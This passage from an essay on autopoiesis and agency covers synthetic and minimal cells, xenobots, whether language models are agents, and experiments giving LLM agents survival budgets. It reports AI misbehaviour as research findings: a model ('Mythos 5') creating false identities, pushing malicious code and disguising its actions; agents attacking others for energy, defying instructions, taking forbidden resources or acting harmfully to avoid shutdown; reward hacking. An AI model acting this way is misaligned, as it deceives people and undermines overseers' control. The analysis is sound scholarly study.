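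The objection that a designed system's needs belong to its designer applies to needs that exist only as numbers in a program, but not to needs that follow from how the system keeps itself in existence, even if someone designed it to work that way.

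## Cells and tissues made in the laboratory

A system whose needs follow from how it maintains itself is easier to build from chemicals than from robot parts. Enzymes and membranes break down without a programmer having to write a rule for it, and ordinary reactions can replace them. Some membranes form spontaneously when their molecules are in water. But a robot's motors do not help make other motors. This is why people who want to build an autopoietic system have mostly turned to chemistry. Stano (2020), in *De l'autopoïèse chimique à la biologie synthétique*, says that the theory of autopoiesis specifies what a network of reactions must do but not which molecules to use.

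Some researchers try to build cells from molecules. Others start with a living bacterium and delete genes until it needs nearly all those that remain to survive. A few take living tissue apart and let the cells form a new kind of body.

### Vesicles that make their own membrane

Varela met the chemist Pier Luigi Luisi at a workshop in Austria in 1983, and they began looking for a simple chemical system that would produce itself. Luisi's group in Zurich started with reverse micelles, tiny droplets of water in an oily solvent, each surrounded by a single layer of a soap called octanoate. When the chemists added octanol, it settled into the layer, and permanganate in the water turned it into more octanoate. The droplets became unstable and split. Stano reports that under some conditions their number rose about tenfold. But the reaction used up the permanganate, which the droplets could not make.

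The group then used vesicles, which are more like cells because a double layer of molecules separates the water inside from the water outside. The vesicles consisted of oleic acid and its salt, oleate. The chemists covered the solution with oleic anhydride, an oil that reacts with water to form more oleic acid. This reaction is slow where the oil and water meet, but when vesicles are present, some of the oil dissolves in their membranes and reacts there, so the membranes grow and eventually divide. The membrane speeds up its own production mainly by giving the oil much more surface on which to react. Stano calculates that, in a similar experiment with micelles, one millilitre of oil in a litre of water could produce about 1,000 square metres of surface.

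These vesicles gained molecules but did not lose any, whereas a cell does both. Zepik, Blöchliger and Luisi (2001), in *A Chemical Model of Homeostasis*, added a reaction that destroys the membrane. Luisi (2015), in *The Minimal Autopoietic Unit*, explains that osmium tetroxide attacks a double bond in the oleate and turns it into a substance that does not form vesicles. Another chemical keeps regenerating the osmium tetroxide. If S is the amount of membrane material, its rate of change is production minus decay:

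dS/dt = v_gen − v_dec

The chemists obtained three outcomes by changing the concentrations:

- When production was faster, the membrane material accumulated and the vesicles multiplied.
- When the rates were equal, the vesicles persisted while their molecules changed.
- When decay was faster, the vesicles dissolved.

In the balanced case, the vesicles keep their form while their matter changes, and they would disappear if production stopped. They are therefore precarious.

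But no part of a vesicle detects a loss of membrane or starts another reaction to make up for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that production and breakdown each run at 5 per cent of the existing membrane a minute. If production then falls to 4 per cent, the vesicle loses 1 per cent of its membrane every minute, and about half of it is gone after 69 minutes.

Luisi himself sees a different weakness. All the chemistry happens at the membrane, and there is no independent metabolism inside. Closure of constraints also requires at least two constraints that depend on each other, and the membrane is the only one this system produces. By that test the vesicle is closer to a candle flame than to a bacterium. Bitbol and Luisi (2004), in *Autopoiesis with or without cognition*, compared a micro-organism with a self-reproducing vesicle and concluded that autopoiesis is necessary for life but not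 sufficient, because a living thing must also be able to adapt to what it takes in. Maturana and Varela had treated autopoiesis as sufficient, so the vesicles gave Luisi a reason to revise the theory that had inspired them.

Newer work puts some of the chemistry inside the vesicle. *Protocell Dynamics* (2025) describes a computer model in which a self-amplifying reaction inside a vesicle makes it swell. If waste escapes quickly enough, the vesicle settles at a steady size. When the modellers lowered the membrane's permeability to waste from 0.015 to 0.01, in the model's units, the vesicle grew until it had too little surface for its volume, and the reaction collapsed. They did not set a maximum size, so this limit of viability arises from the simulated chemistry, much as the glider's limits arise from Conway's rules.

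### Building a cell from biological parts

The early vesicles made only their own boundary, which Stano calls "shell" reproduction. A cell also has to reproduce its core, which is far harder with biological molecules. In the 1990s, chemists put an RNA-copying enzyme inside growing vesicles. The RNA and the membrane both increased, but nothing made more of the enzyme. Making proteins requires ribosomes, and making ribosomes requires dozens of other proteins and RNA strands.

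Researchers have since combined more of these functions. The vesicles in *A synthetic cell with integrated DNA self-replication and membrane biosynthesis* (final version 2026) read a small genome, copy it and make membrane molecules. The genome encodes only six proteins, so the researchers have to supply the machinery that reads it.

In July 2026 Kate Adamala's group at the University of Minnesota announced SpudCell, which also grows and divides. Adamala's team had not yet been through peer review when they released the paper. According to SynBioBeta's *The Cell Built from Scratch That Will Change How Biology Is Engineered*, SpudCell's genome has about 90,000 base pairs (the letters of DNA) on seven separate molecules. Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026) describes the "feeder" vesicles that fuse with the cell and release supplies into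 it. The cell does part of each task:

| Task | What the cell does | What it gets from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Making proteins | Supplies the instructions in its DNA | Ribosomes from *E. coli* and a set of 36 purified proteins |
| Copying DNA | Makes proteins that do the copying | Raw materials |
| Growing | Makes a membrane protein that captures feeders | Feeders containing lipids, sugar and enzymes, and a chemical prompt to fuse with them |
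| Dividing | Makes a membrane protein that attracts others, which crowd together and bend the membrane until it splits | Mechanical help with repeated divisions |

Hunt (2026), in *Scientists say they have built a cell from scratch*, reports that each generation takes about 12 hours and needs feeding, and that the process falters after about five generations. Scientific American's *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* gives two possible reasons. The ribosomes may become too dilute. If feeding supplied no more, each cell would have an average of one thirty-second of the original stock after five divisions. The cells also do not divide their DNA reliably, and only about 30 per cent have the full genome after five rounds. If the risk were the same at every division, roughly one cell in five would lose part of its genome each time.

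SpudCell contains a small loop of the kind that theorists of autopoiesis look for. The capture protein brings in feeders, the feeders bring ribosomes, and the ribosomes make more capture protein. A cell that stopped making this protein would soon become inactive, so its activity depends partly on itself. But the cell makes neither its ribosomes nor the lipids of its boundary, and its genome has no genes for metabolism, so it depends on materials supplied from outside.

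SpudCell also shows little sign of adaptivity. Adamala's team introduced a mutation that made some cells produce more capture protein, and those cells grew faster and became more common. The researchers inserted the mutation themselves, according to Lab Manager's *Synthetic Cell System Integrates Growth, Genome Replication, and Division*. The experiment shows that genetic differences affect how well cells compete, but not that any cell detects a shortage and responds to it. In Science News's *No, SpudCells aren’t alive*, Adamala says the cells are "obviously not living".

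*The Triadic Principle of Biology* (2026) proposes that an autonomous cell cannot permanently outsource its metabolism, its boundary or its heredity. Outsourcing means depending, for more than several generations, on a highly specific input that the system cannot make. Ribosomes clearly count and sugar does not. But vitamin B12 is also highly specific, and humans cannot make it, so the rule read literally might exclude us. A better rule would depend on how much of its own machinery a system makes. Humans import a few small parts of their enzymes, whereas SpudCell imports the equipment that makes all its proteins.

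### Cutting a living cell down

Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States began with *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats. They built its genome chemically, tested which genes it could lose, and put the reduced genome into a related cell. In 2016 they announced the result, JCVI-syn3.0, which had 473 genes, fewer than any natural organism known to grow on its own in the laboratory. Nobody knew what 149 of the genes did. The cells varied widely in size and shape. A successor, JCVI-syn3A, has 19 more genes and divides more normally. Researchers reported in 2021 that seven of the added genes were enough to restore normal division.

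A minimal cell makes its own ribosomes, enzymes and transporters, assembles its own membrane, and uses the transporters to control what enters. It needs a rich broth that supplies many small molecules ready-made, but it must turn them into a cell itself. It is therefore autonomous by the organizational account.

A minimal cell is less clearly an agent, because a steady supply of food makes most regulation unnecessary, and researchers were able to delete some of the genes for it. Stano discusses a hypothetical cell with only about 200 genes, which biologists would recognise as alive, although it "would not be an adaptive system". A real minimal cell probably retains some regulation, since its enzymes can still respond to the build-up of their products. But researchers can remove much of a cell's adaptivity without killing it, which supports Di Paolo's view that adaptivity requires more than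 self-production.

Jay Lennon's group let the minimal cell evolve for 2,000 generations, and it regained the fitness it had lost when researchers cut down its genome. But this happened through natural selection among its descendants, which does not help an individual cell that cannot adjust to a new food.

The first cell with a synthetic genome got the rest of its parts from an existing bacterium. Recent *Mycoplasma* research makes the recipient cell's contribution look smaller. *Selection-free whole genome transplantation revives dead microbes* (2026) describes inactivating a bacterium's own genome before inserting a synthetic one. The cell revived, and the researchers call it a living cell made from non-living parts.

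This description is fair in one respect, because the recipient could no longer renew itself. But its membrane and protein-making machinery, which a living cell had made, still worked. In terms of closure, the researchers disabled one constraint, the genome, and replaced it before the others wore out, while there was still machinery to read the new genome. The experiment supports the idea that a cell's life depends on how its parts maintain one another, and that a cell can lose this organization before it falls apart. It does not show that anyone can yet assemble those parts from scratch.

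### Bodies made from frog cells

Xenobots are named after *Xenopus laevis*, the African clawed frog. In 2020 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard used a computer to search for simulated bodies that would move in a chosen way. Blackiston then built some of the best designs from embryonic frog skin and heart muscle cells, and the contracting muscle pushed them along. Later xenobots formed without sculpting. When the researchers left cells from an early embryo together in a dish, the cells formed a ball and grew cilia, the tiny beating hairs that move mucus over a tadpole's skin. These cilia make the xenobot swim. Xenobots live for a week or more on the yolk stored in their cells, and they can close a cut.

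In 2021 the same four researchers put swimming xenobots in a dish with tens of thousands of loose frog cells. The moving xenobots pushed some of the cells into piles. Piles of about 50 cells or more could stick together, grow cilia over several days and swim away as new xenobots. Most lines died out after a generation or so. The researchers used a computer search to find a better shape for the parents, and the resulting C-shaped parents collected larger piles and kept the process going for longer.

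The researchers called this self-replication, which is accurate if it means only that xenobots cause more xenobots to form. But the parents make none of the cells in their offspring. They gather finished cells supplied to them, just as the Truss Link robots attached finished links. The offspring don't inherit the C shape either, because the piles of cells round up into balls. Replication also does nothing to maintain the individual, since a xenobot with no loose cells around it lasts just as long as one that replicates.

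Every cell in a xenobot makes its own membrane and enzymes and regulates what passes in and out, as it would in a frog. It is less clear whether the whole body does anything comparable. The body distinguishes itself from its surroundings, since its cells stick together and repair cuts. It is also the source of the change in its surroundings, since its own cilia move it. But swimming does not bring it food, and we need not assume that it swims to stay alive. A xenobot that kept still might well live longer, because it would use up its yolk more slowly. On the organizational account, the cilia therefore have no function in the xenobot, although swimming is the most agent-like thing it does. Closing a cut is a better case because it helps preserve the body, but it regulates the body itself rather than its interactions with the environment.

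Levin and his colleagues sometimes call xenobots living machines. The frog cells have their ordinary genome, and the researchers did not design their metabolism, their cilia or their tendency to stick together. In the early experiments the researchers designed the arrangement of the cells, but in later ones even that came mostly from the cells. So a xenobot consists of natural agents in an artificial arrangement. Whether this makes the whole an agent depends on how much the cells need the arrangement. The loose cells in the replication experiment survived outside a body long enough for xenobots to collect them, so a single cell seems to depend on its xenobot much less than a heart muscle cell depends on its frog.

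## Why this tradition denies agency to current AI

Each cell in a xenobot makes and repairs itself, whether or not the xenobot is an agent. No part of a language model does this. In *Transforming Agency* (first posted in 2024, last revised in March 2026), Barandiaran and Lola Almendros, a researcher at the University of Salamanca, give the fullest argument that language models are therefore not agents.

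### How a language model produces an answer

Barandiaran and Almendros begin with how language models work, using OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) as their main example. A language model breaks a text into short pieces, turns them into numbers, and combines these with its own stored numbers, called parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. The result is a probability for each of about 50,000 pieces that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A long answer takes hundreds of runs, and only the text carries over from one run to the next. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

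Training sets the parameters. In the main stage, the model guesses the next piece of an existing text, a formula called a loss function measures the error, and the training program changes the parameters slightly to reduce it. An untrained model might continue "Elephants don't play" with "purple" where the text has "chess". GPT-3 learned from about 200 billion words, the equivalent of some two million books. Later training favours answers that people, or other models, rate highly.

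### The verdict on each condition

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions of the 2009 definition (individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry).

A language model lacks individuality because its activity neither makes nor sustains it. Engineers build it, and answering a question does not change its parameters. It is also hard to say what the individual would be. The text changes with every conversation, the parameters are a fixed set of operations that apply to any text, and the computer runs in the same way whether or not it is doing anything useful. A bacterium does not raise this difficulty, because its own reactions build the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.

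Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model has no norms of its own because it is not precarious and because engineers chose the loss function that shaped it. They add that a model does not notice its mistakes as it makes them, although it can often find them when asked. They accept that its answers look purposeful, and call them "purpose-structured", but deny that the model itself has the purpose. For example, a model's cake recipe lists the steps in a workable order because the people who wrote the recipes it learned from wanted a cake.

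They judge the model less harshly on asymmetry, saying that it fails this condition only partially. A prompt sets it going, and it then runs on towards an answer like a ball rolling downhill. But each word it adds changes what it processes next, so it partly shapes its own course.

Barandiaran and Almendros do not require an agent to be alive, since they accept that a network of habits could also sustain itself. They also concede that their verdict depends on a theory of mind. If thinking consists in drawing inferences from representations of the world, it is hard to deny that a model thinks when it infers from a weather report that you should take an umbrella. They reply that an action needs a purpose, and that reaching for a bicycle is different from being blown towards it by the wind. They are right that an action needs a purpose, but the example does not show that the purpose must belong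 to something that maintains itself.

### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model an automaton, meaning that it carries out long sequences of operations without supervision but does not define its own identity or norms. They reserve "action" for what an agent does, and use "task" for anything that a person does as an action and a machine does as an operation, such as translating a letter.

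Barandiaran and Almendros call a chatbot an "interlocutor automaton". It keeps up its side of a conversation and connects its user to the huge body of writing it learned from, like a library that talks. People often imagine conversations with absent friends and fill in the replies themselves. A chatbot supplies the replies, but the user still provides the sense that somebody is there. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has described such systems as having agency without intelligence. Barandiaran and Almendros instead call them collective intelligence without agency, because the intelligence came from the people who wrote the texts and rated the answers.

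Barandiaran and Almendros are just as critical of people who dismiss the models as mere statistics, partly because this encourages everyone to ignore what the models can do. Gardner and Baulin come close to this when they describe "beliefs" and "goals" as our interpretations of operations on large arrays of numbers. Barandiaran and Almendros answer that a brain can also be described as a collection of random processes, so describing the basic mechanism never settles the matter. They are right, and their own argument depends on this point. A bacterium is ordinary chemistry at the level of its molecules, and the tradition's whole case is that the organization of those molecules makes it an agent.

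### Jaeger's algorithms and Soto's makers

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) reaches the same conclusion about algorithms in general. He contrasts the open world of an organism with the defined world of an algorithm, as does the 2024 paper he led on how organisms pick out what is relevant. He also gives a more physical reason. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one computer can run any program. In a cell, enzymes read the genome, and the genome specifies those same enzymes, as if the tape of a Turing machine made the head that reads it. The enzymes also work only if they fold correctly, which depends on conditions inside the cell that no gene specifies. Jaeger argues that putting the program into a robot does not change this, because engineers still supply the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the program.

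An algorithm also uses no energy to persist, since storing, erasing and reloading it does not change how it works. Jaeger infers that making models larger will not make them agents, because agency depends on organization, not scale. This seems correct in his sense of "agency".

Jaeger's claims about what algorithms can do are much less convincing. He lists seven marks of general intelligence and argues that algorithms can have only reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning. In his view, they cannot use common sense, cope with ambiguity, set goals or find new ways to represent what they know. He says that a purely formal system has no double meanings. Yet *Transforming Agency*, which shares most of his premises, reports that language models can explain jokes and translate according to context, so these abilities do not require self-production.

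Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, hold that any agency a machine seems to have belongs to its makers. They ask who would judge whether an AI system's "action" had succeeded, the system or its creator. This question shows what the tradition means by a norm. They cite the anatomist Xavier Bichat, who observed that living things can fall ill but rocks and planets cannot. A planet that leaves its orbit is not sick. Soto and Sonnenschein would presumably say the same of a model that gives wrong answers, since it is defective only by our standards.

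Soto and Sonnenschein go further than most of the tradition in arguing that agency is inseparable from the materials of life. They say that a hammer can be made from many materials, but an organism's functions cannot be separated from its proteins and membranes. The agents we know of are made of such things. But Maturana and Varela thought that different materials could realize the same organization, and Soto and Sonnenschein's argument does not show that this is wrong.

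*On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) argues that only living agents generate their own motivation, and predicts that simulated agents will therefore be prone to reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way that defeats its purpose. But living agents do this too, as when nicotine stimulates a smoker's reward system without supplying anything her body needs. So reward hacking is weak evidence that a system lacks motivation of its own.

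### What the systems of 2026 change

The original GPT-3 is a poor guide to current systems. *Transforming Agency* lists five additions that engineers make to turn a language model into an "agent": stored memory, planning, checking its own output, using tools such as web browsers, and cooperating with other models. Systems in 2026 combine these additions and can work for long periods without supervision.

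Suppose someone types one instruction and the system then takes 500 steps, each of which runs a search, edits a file or starts another program. After the instruction, everything the model receives results from the system's own actions. The parameters still have no memory, but the system does, in its files and its record of the work so far. Its earlier actions therefore affect its later ones, and it may find and correct a mistake without anyone pointing it out. Starting with a request does not count against its agency, since a dog that fetches a stick on command is still an agent.

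Fourie describes a more troubling case, which the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute reported after testing Anthropic's model Mythos 5. While pursuing the goal of a cyber-security test, the model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several false identities, and tried to persuade one of the maintainers to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. The testers set the goal, but the description "it answers prompts" covers little beyond how the episode began.

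Such a system also meets the asymmetry condition as the 2009 paper defined it. If the maintainer had approved the code, Mythos 5 would have changed how it could interact with that software from then on. This is modulation, although a melting ice sheet also modulates its surroundings. Barandiaran's 2026 restatement ties asymmetry to the system's own norms, and Mythos 5 would still fail that version.

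The evidence of weak performance is also dated. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that errors accumulate when no person catches them, so a cake recipe carried out with 98 per cent accuracy might still end with eggshells in a bowl in the fridge. If each step succeeds 98 per cent of the time and no errors are corrected, a 50-step task goes entirely right only about 36 per cent of the time. They also cite tests published between 2023 and 2025 on which models scored far below people. In one episode, however, Mythos 5 pursued a plan through several steps and adapted when someone challenged it. This does not show that errors no longer accumulate, but poor performance is no longer a safe premise for denying models agency. Barandiaran and Almendros did not base their verdict on poor performance, and called it an open empirical question whether models could work "as if" they were agents.

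None of this affects the claims about self-production and precariousness. Keeping notes does not keep a system's processors running, and deleting the notes leaves its parameters unchanged. Training on a model's own output comes a little closer to self-production. *Transforming Agency* describes one method in which a model criticizes and revises its answers according to written principles, and engineers then train it on the revisions. In another, the Chinese company DeepSeek used a large model to generate about 800,000 chains of reasoning for smaller models to learn from. Models therefore help to shape models, but people choose the principles and run the training, and the models would not decay if the training stopped.

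Lacking agency in this tradition's sense does not make current AI systems safe. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that the lack of genuine agency might be a safety feature, because a system that can create its own norms might also revolt. Jaeger thought it extremely unlikely that an AI system with goals at odds with ours would escape the environment set up for it, and he expected algorithms to depend on people for their effects on the world. Yet Mythos 5 deceived people and hid what it had done without having any norms of its own in the tradition's sense. Deception of this kind seems to require a goal and some ability to predict how others will react, but the goal does not seem to have to be intrinsic.

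Soto and Sonnenschein say that any harm from AI would be entirely attributable to human agency. Fourie reports that in several recent incidents nobody has attributed the system's actions to any particular agent, whether the company or its developers. The tradition can still hold the company responsible, but holding it responsible does not establish where the action came from, since an owner may have to pay for something her dog did.

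### Goals learned from consequences

Patrick Butlin thinks that agency needs much less than self-production. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) compares two ways of training a system. In supervised learning, the system receives the right answer for each example, as a language model does when it learns to predict the next word. In reinforcement learning, it receives a score for how things turn out. Both kinds of system learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs, which is enough for agency by the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria. But Butlin argues that only reinforcement learning produces systems that exploit how their outputs affect what they encounter next to do well over a whole episode. For example, a chess program trained this way may give up a bishop because of what will follow eight moves later. He concludes that systems trained by reinforcement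 are agents, unlike those trained only by supervision.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that a system that searches ahead using a model of its environment may even act for reasons. By these tests, a language model trained only to predict text is not an agent, but one that has also had reinforcement training on long tasks may well be.

The tradition would answer that the score is arbitrary. If the programmer reversed its sign, the same chess program would learn to lose, and nothing about the program would make this a mistake. No one can make starvation good for a bacterium in this way. This answer is sound, but it shows only that learned goals are not intrinsic norms, and Butlin's account does not need them to be. His theory explains why the program gives up the bishop, and a theory of self-production does not. To reject his view, the tradition has to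 show that a goal which explains behaviour this well is still not the system's own. Its only argument for this is that a system can have goals of its own only if something is at stake for it.

### A history of one's own

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, also refuse to make life a condition of agency, but they ask for more than learning from a score. An agent, for them, is a system that things can be "up to". It is up to a cat whether it scratches the sofa, and not up to it whether it sheds hair. What an agent does always depends on its surroundings, on the range of things it can do, and on what it has learned as an individual. It must also be able to form new goals. A capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may start trying to crack everything it finds.

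On van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's view, the tradition's favourite example of an agent, a single-celled organism, is not an agent, because its response to light depends on what kind of organism it is and not on its own experience. The tradition's defenders can reply that van Lier and Muñoz-Gil are describing a richer kind of agent, which depends on the simpler kind. They can add that a history matters only if it belongs to someone. Engineers can copy an AI system's stored memories to a second machine or delete them, and neither is good or bad for the system.

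However, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's account has one clear advantage. An unconscious man's sweating seemed to meet all three conditions of the 2009 definition, but on their account it is not something he does, because it is not up to him.

In 2024 they judged that language models were not yet agents, mainly because people still prescribed what the models should learn. They thought that combining two existing designs might change this. One was a simulated town whose inhabitants, each run by a language model, had memories and made plans, though they sometimes recalled the wrong event or embellished what had happened. The other used a language model to design and run chemical experiments. Many systems in 2026 have both stored memory and tools, so the 2024 judgement needs revisiting, but it is less clear that they form new goals in the required sense. Mythos 5 created false identities as a means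 to the goal it already had, whereas the monkey goes on cracking things that contain no food.

### Goals given by evolution

Critics of the tradition can point out that organisms did not choose their goals either. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil hold that every autonomous system starts with goals from a designer, whether a programmer or, metaphorically, nature. If natural selection gave bacteria their need for sugar, it seems unfair to disqualify a model as an agent because engineers chose its loss function.

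The best answer to the objection from evolution is the same as for designed needs, that the origin of a standard does not matter so long as the system's own way of existing maintains it. A bacterium would still need sugar if natural selection stopped tomorrow. But a trained model also keeps its tendencies after its engineers have deleted the loss function, so by the same reasoning the origin of its goals cannot count against it. Barandiaran and Almendros emphasize that the loss function is external, and Jaeger puts even more emphasis on the claim that an algorithm's goals are always imposed from outside. Once the tradition has answered the objection from evolution in this way, neither point supports denying agency to current AI.

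The remaining issue is precariousness. A bacterium that did everything wrong would soon die, but a model that answered every question wrongly would last as long as one that answered every question correctly, unless people decided to withdraw it.

### Is the criterion only a definition?

A critic may still suspect that the argument depends on its definition of "agent". If an agent is something that produces itself, the definition already excludes language models.

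Barandiaran and his colleagues began with an idea that existing definitions of agency share, that an agent is a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms. An engineer can accept this much. Their next step is disputed. They argue, rather than stipulate, that "by itself" and "goals" make sense only for a system that individuates itself and has something to lose. Anyone who finds that argument unconvincing can still keep the shared idea.

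Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that one can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame, and they make this argument for each essential property that the 2009 paper proposed. The tradition can accept part of this. Nothing in a bacterium is precarious over a single second, so one has to choose a longer period to find precariousness. But choosing an hour or a day does not determine whether the cell's enzymes would run down without the rest of the cell.

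A definition is partly a choice, and whether it is a good one depends on its purpose. Zoologists group whales with other mammals because this explains their lungs and milk, while someone studying how animals move through water has reason to group them with fish. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) likewise looks for the one property of agents that explains the others. It proposes the ability to model what the outcomes of one's actions would be, which artificial systems could have as well as natural ones.

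Self-production explains why a bacterium has to feed, why it can die, and why sugar is good for it. The ability to model outcomes explains why a system plans, tries another route when one is blocked, and hides what it has done. Mythos 5 seems to model outcomes without producing itself, while a bacterium produces itself but models outcomes little or not at all. These look like two real kinds of system that are both called agents. The tradition is right that current AI is not the kind of system it studies, and Barandiaran and Almendros mostly state this carefully. They write that language models are not *autonomous* agents, but grant that some may already deserve the phrase if it means only a system that efficiently completes a series of tasks. They also leave open whether some future form of digital agency might meet their conditions.

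Jaeger would rather drop the term "AI agent" because he thinks "algorithm" is sufficient. But "algorithm" covers both a program that adds a column of numbers and one that invents a false identity to get its code approved, and people who have to deal with the second kind need a word that distinguishes it from the first.

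## Language-model agents with a budget to live on

Several researchers have tried to make a language-model agent's existence depend on its own activity, by deducting from a budget each time it acts and stopping it when the budget runs out. The deductions are meant to work like a metabolism. Some of these agents act to keep themselves running, and occasionally they put this ahead of their task.

### Scarcity in a simulated world

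Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language-model agents on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gained 50 by stepping on an energy source, and died when it ran out. It could also share energy, use 150 units to produce an offspring, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The agents received these rules but no instruction to survive.

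In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and two Gemini 2.5 models attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the five, gave energy away in 83.3 per cent of trials.

In another test, the researchers told agents to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the path was safe, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied. When the path crossed poison that the instructions described as deadly, these three models complied in a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

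Masumori and Ikegami call the attacks evidence of "genuine survival instincts", but the evidence is thin. All the rates are multiples of a sixth, which suggests six trials per model in each condition. The treasure test also has a simpler explanation, because an agent that cares only about the treasure still has a reason to turn back if it expects the poison to kill it, since it cannot collect anything once dead. The models that went ahead got only about half as far north as they did on the safe path, which suggests they died on the way.

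Energy in this world is only a score, so the 150 units that an agent used for each offspring did not pay for any of the computing. The researchers paid to run the agents, and they studied unrestricted reproduction only with GPT-4o-mini because a growing population made the bill prohibitive.

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, tied the score more closely to computing. Five small models paid for each token (piece of text) they generated, earned energy by answering exam questions, and shut down at zero. A call to a model cost

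C = 0.015 × T × S^0.5

where T is the number of tokens and S is the model's size. For the largest model, with S = 9, 1,000 tokens cost 45 units, and when its instructions were to maximize its own energy it lasted an average of 5.2 rounds out of 30. The researchers then changed the exponent from 0.5 to 0, so that 1,000 tokens cost every model 15 units. No agent shut down in any run.

The agents' behaviour also depended on their instructions. In the main experiment, agents told to maximize their own energy never gave any away. When told to maximize the group's total, they donated energy to revive agents that had shut down. One small model never shut down under the selfish instruction, but under the group instruction it spent 29 per cent of its actions on donations and shut down in 40 per cent of runs. Hansen and colleagues use "survival" only as an analogy, and warn that different wording could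 change the results considerably.

### Does acting to survive show that something is at stake?

*Survive at All Costs* (2026) recounts other tests in which models also did harmful things to avoid replacement or shutdown. One explanation is that the models have something to lose. Another, suggested by Masumori and Ikegami, is that models learn from human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival.

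*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) also explains such behaviour as imitation of how people talk about survival. In its tests, longer prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, and more constrained prompts reduced it in most. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), by contrast, the agents had no task, and none tried to continue beyond the end of its session.

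*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) compared 11 models in another simulated world with scarce resources. Some followed the rules, some took forbidden resources, and others did one or the other depending on circumstances. Since all the models faced the same kind of scarcity, the differences presumably came from their training. But species also differ in how they respond to hunger, so this is weak evidence against the models having a stake in their own survival.

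The relevant question is what the behaviour depends on now, not whether it originated in human text, since bacteria inherited their tendencies too.

When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the instructions, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3 to 16.7 per cent, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50. They suggest that GPT-4o's earlier attacks may have reflected a genuine instinct rather than strategic play. The opposite conclusion seems more natural, because the attacks fell when the description changed but what happened to an agent at zero energy did not. If there were six trials in each condition, though, chance alone would produce a difference as large as GPT-4o's about 8 per cent of the time.

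A better experiment would vary the words and the consequences separately. In one condition, running out of energy would stop the agent, but the instructions would describe this neutrally or leave the agent to find out. In another, the instructions would mention death, but running out would have no effect. If the behaviour depended on the word "death", it would come from human text, whereas if it depended on the real consequence regardless of wording, the agent would at least be tracking its own continuation. Masumori and Ikegami found that replacing "attack and kill" with "attack" made little difference, but their instructions still said that agents would die. The agents were also given lists of their descendants and asked to describe their feelings.

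Even a clear result would show only that an agent *follows* a norm of survival, which Barandiaran and Egbert distinguish from establishing one. A programmer could make a chess program resist being switched off, even though switching it off would do it no damage. An unconscious patient has a great deal to lose but does nothing to protect himself from danger. Finding out whether something is at stake for a system requires stopping its activity and seeing what breaks down as a result.

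### Twelve weeks of OpenLife

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave their agents real expenses and internet access. The language model in each agent retains nothing between sessions. Programs around it store memories, collect information and start it on a schedule. In each session, the model reads files from earlier sessions, including a description of the agent's identity, and it can rewrite them.

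Of the six agents, two ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on Gemma 4. The researchers set up accounts and repaired faults but did not direct the agents' daily activity. They report on about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026.

Each call to a model reduced the agent's budget, and running out counted as death. The opening balance was 600 dollars. No agent earned enough to keep itself going, so from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of 15 dollars a day. In June an agent called sami sold a stranger a copy of a short book it had compiled from its essays for 5 dollars, the project's first outside income. That was about 1 per cent of the roughly 500 dollars paid in allowance by then.

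Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the shortfall. The internet is built for people, and phone verification and tests that check for human users shut agents out. The agents were also much better at solving problems they were given than at finding problems whose solution would keep them running.

The agents responded to their budgets by saving, waiting and changing strategy, which is something like adaptivity, but much of the adjustment came from the researchers. In the clearest case, the schedule at first woke sami every five minutes, and sami used most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and only later let agents set it themselves.

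Two measurements are meant to show the agents becoming more lifelike. The first covers about 10,500 messages on Discord, a chat service. A message counts as a reaction if somebody else wrote within the previous 15 minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise. Spontaneous messages were rare at first and later made up most of the total. But a message can count as spontaneous even if it was prompted by the timer that wakes the agents, or if it replies to a message sent more than 15 minutes earlier.

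The second measurement tests whether the agents became different from one another. A program turns each text into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar content lie close together. For each text, let a be its average distance from the same agent's other texts, and b its average distance from the texts of the nearest other agent. The score, a standard measure of separation, is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.2. A score near 0 means that the agents are hard to tell apart. For texts the agents wrote unprompted, the score rose from near 0 in early April to a peak in mid-May, then settled well above its starting level. In their Discord conversations it stayed near 0.

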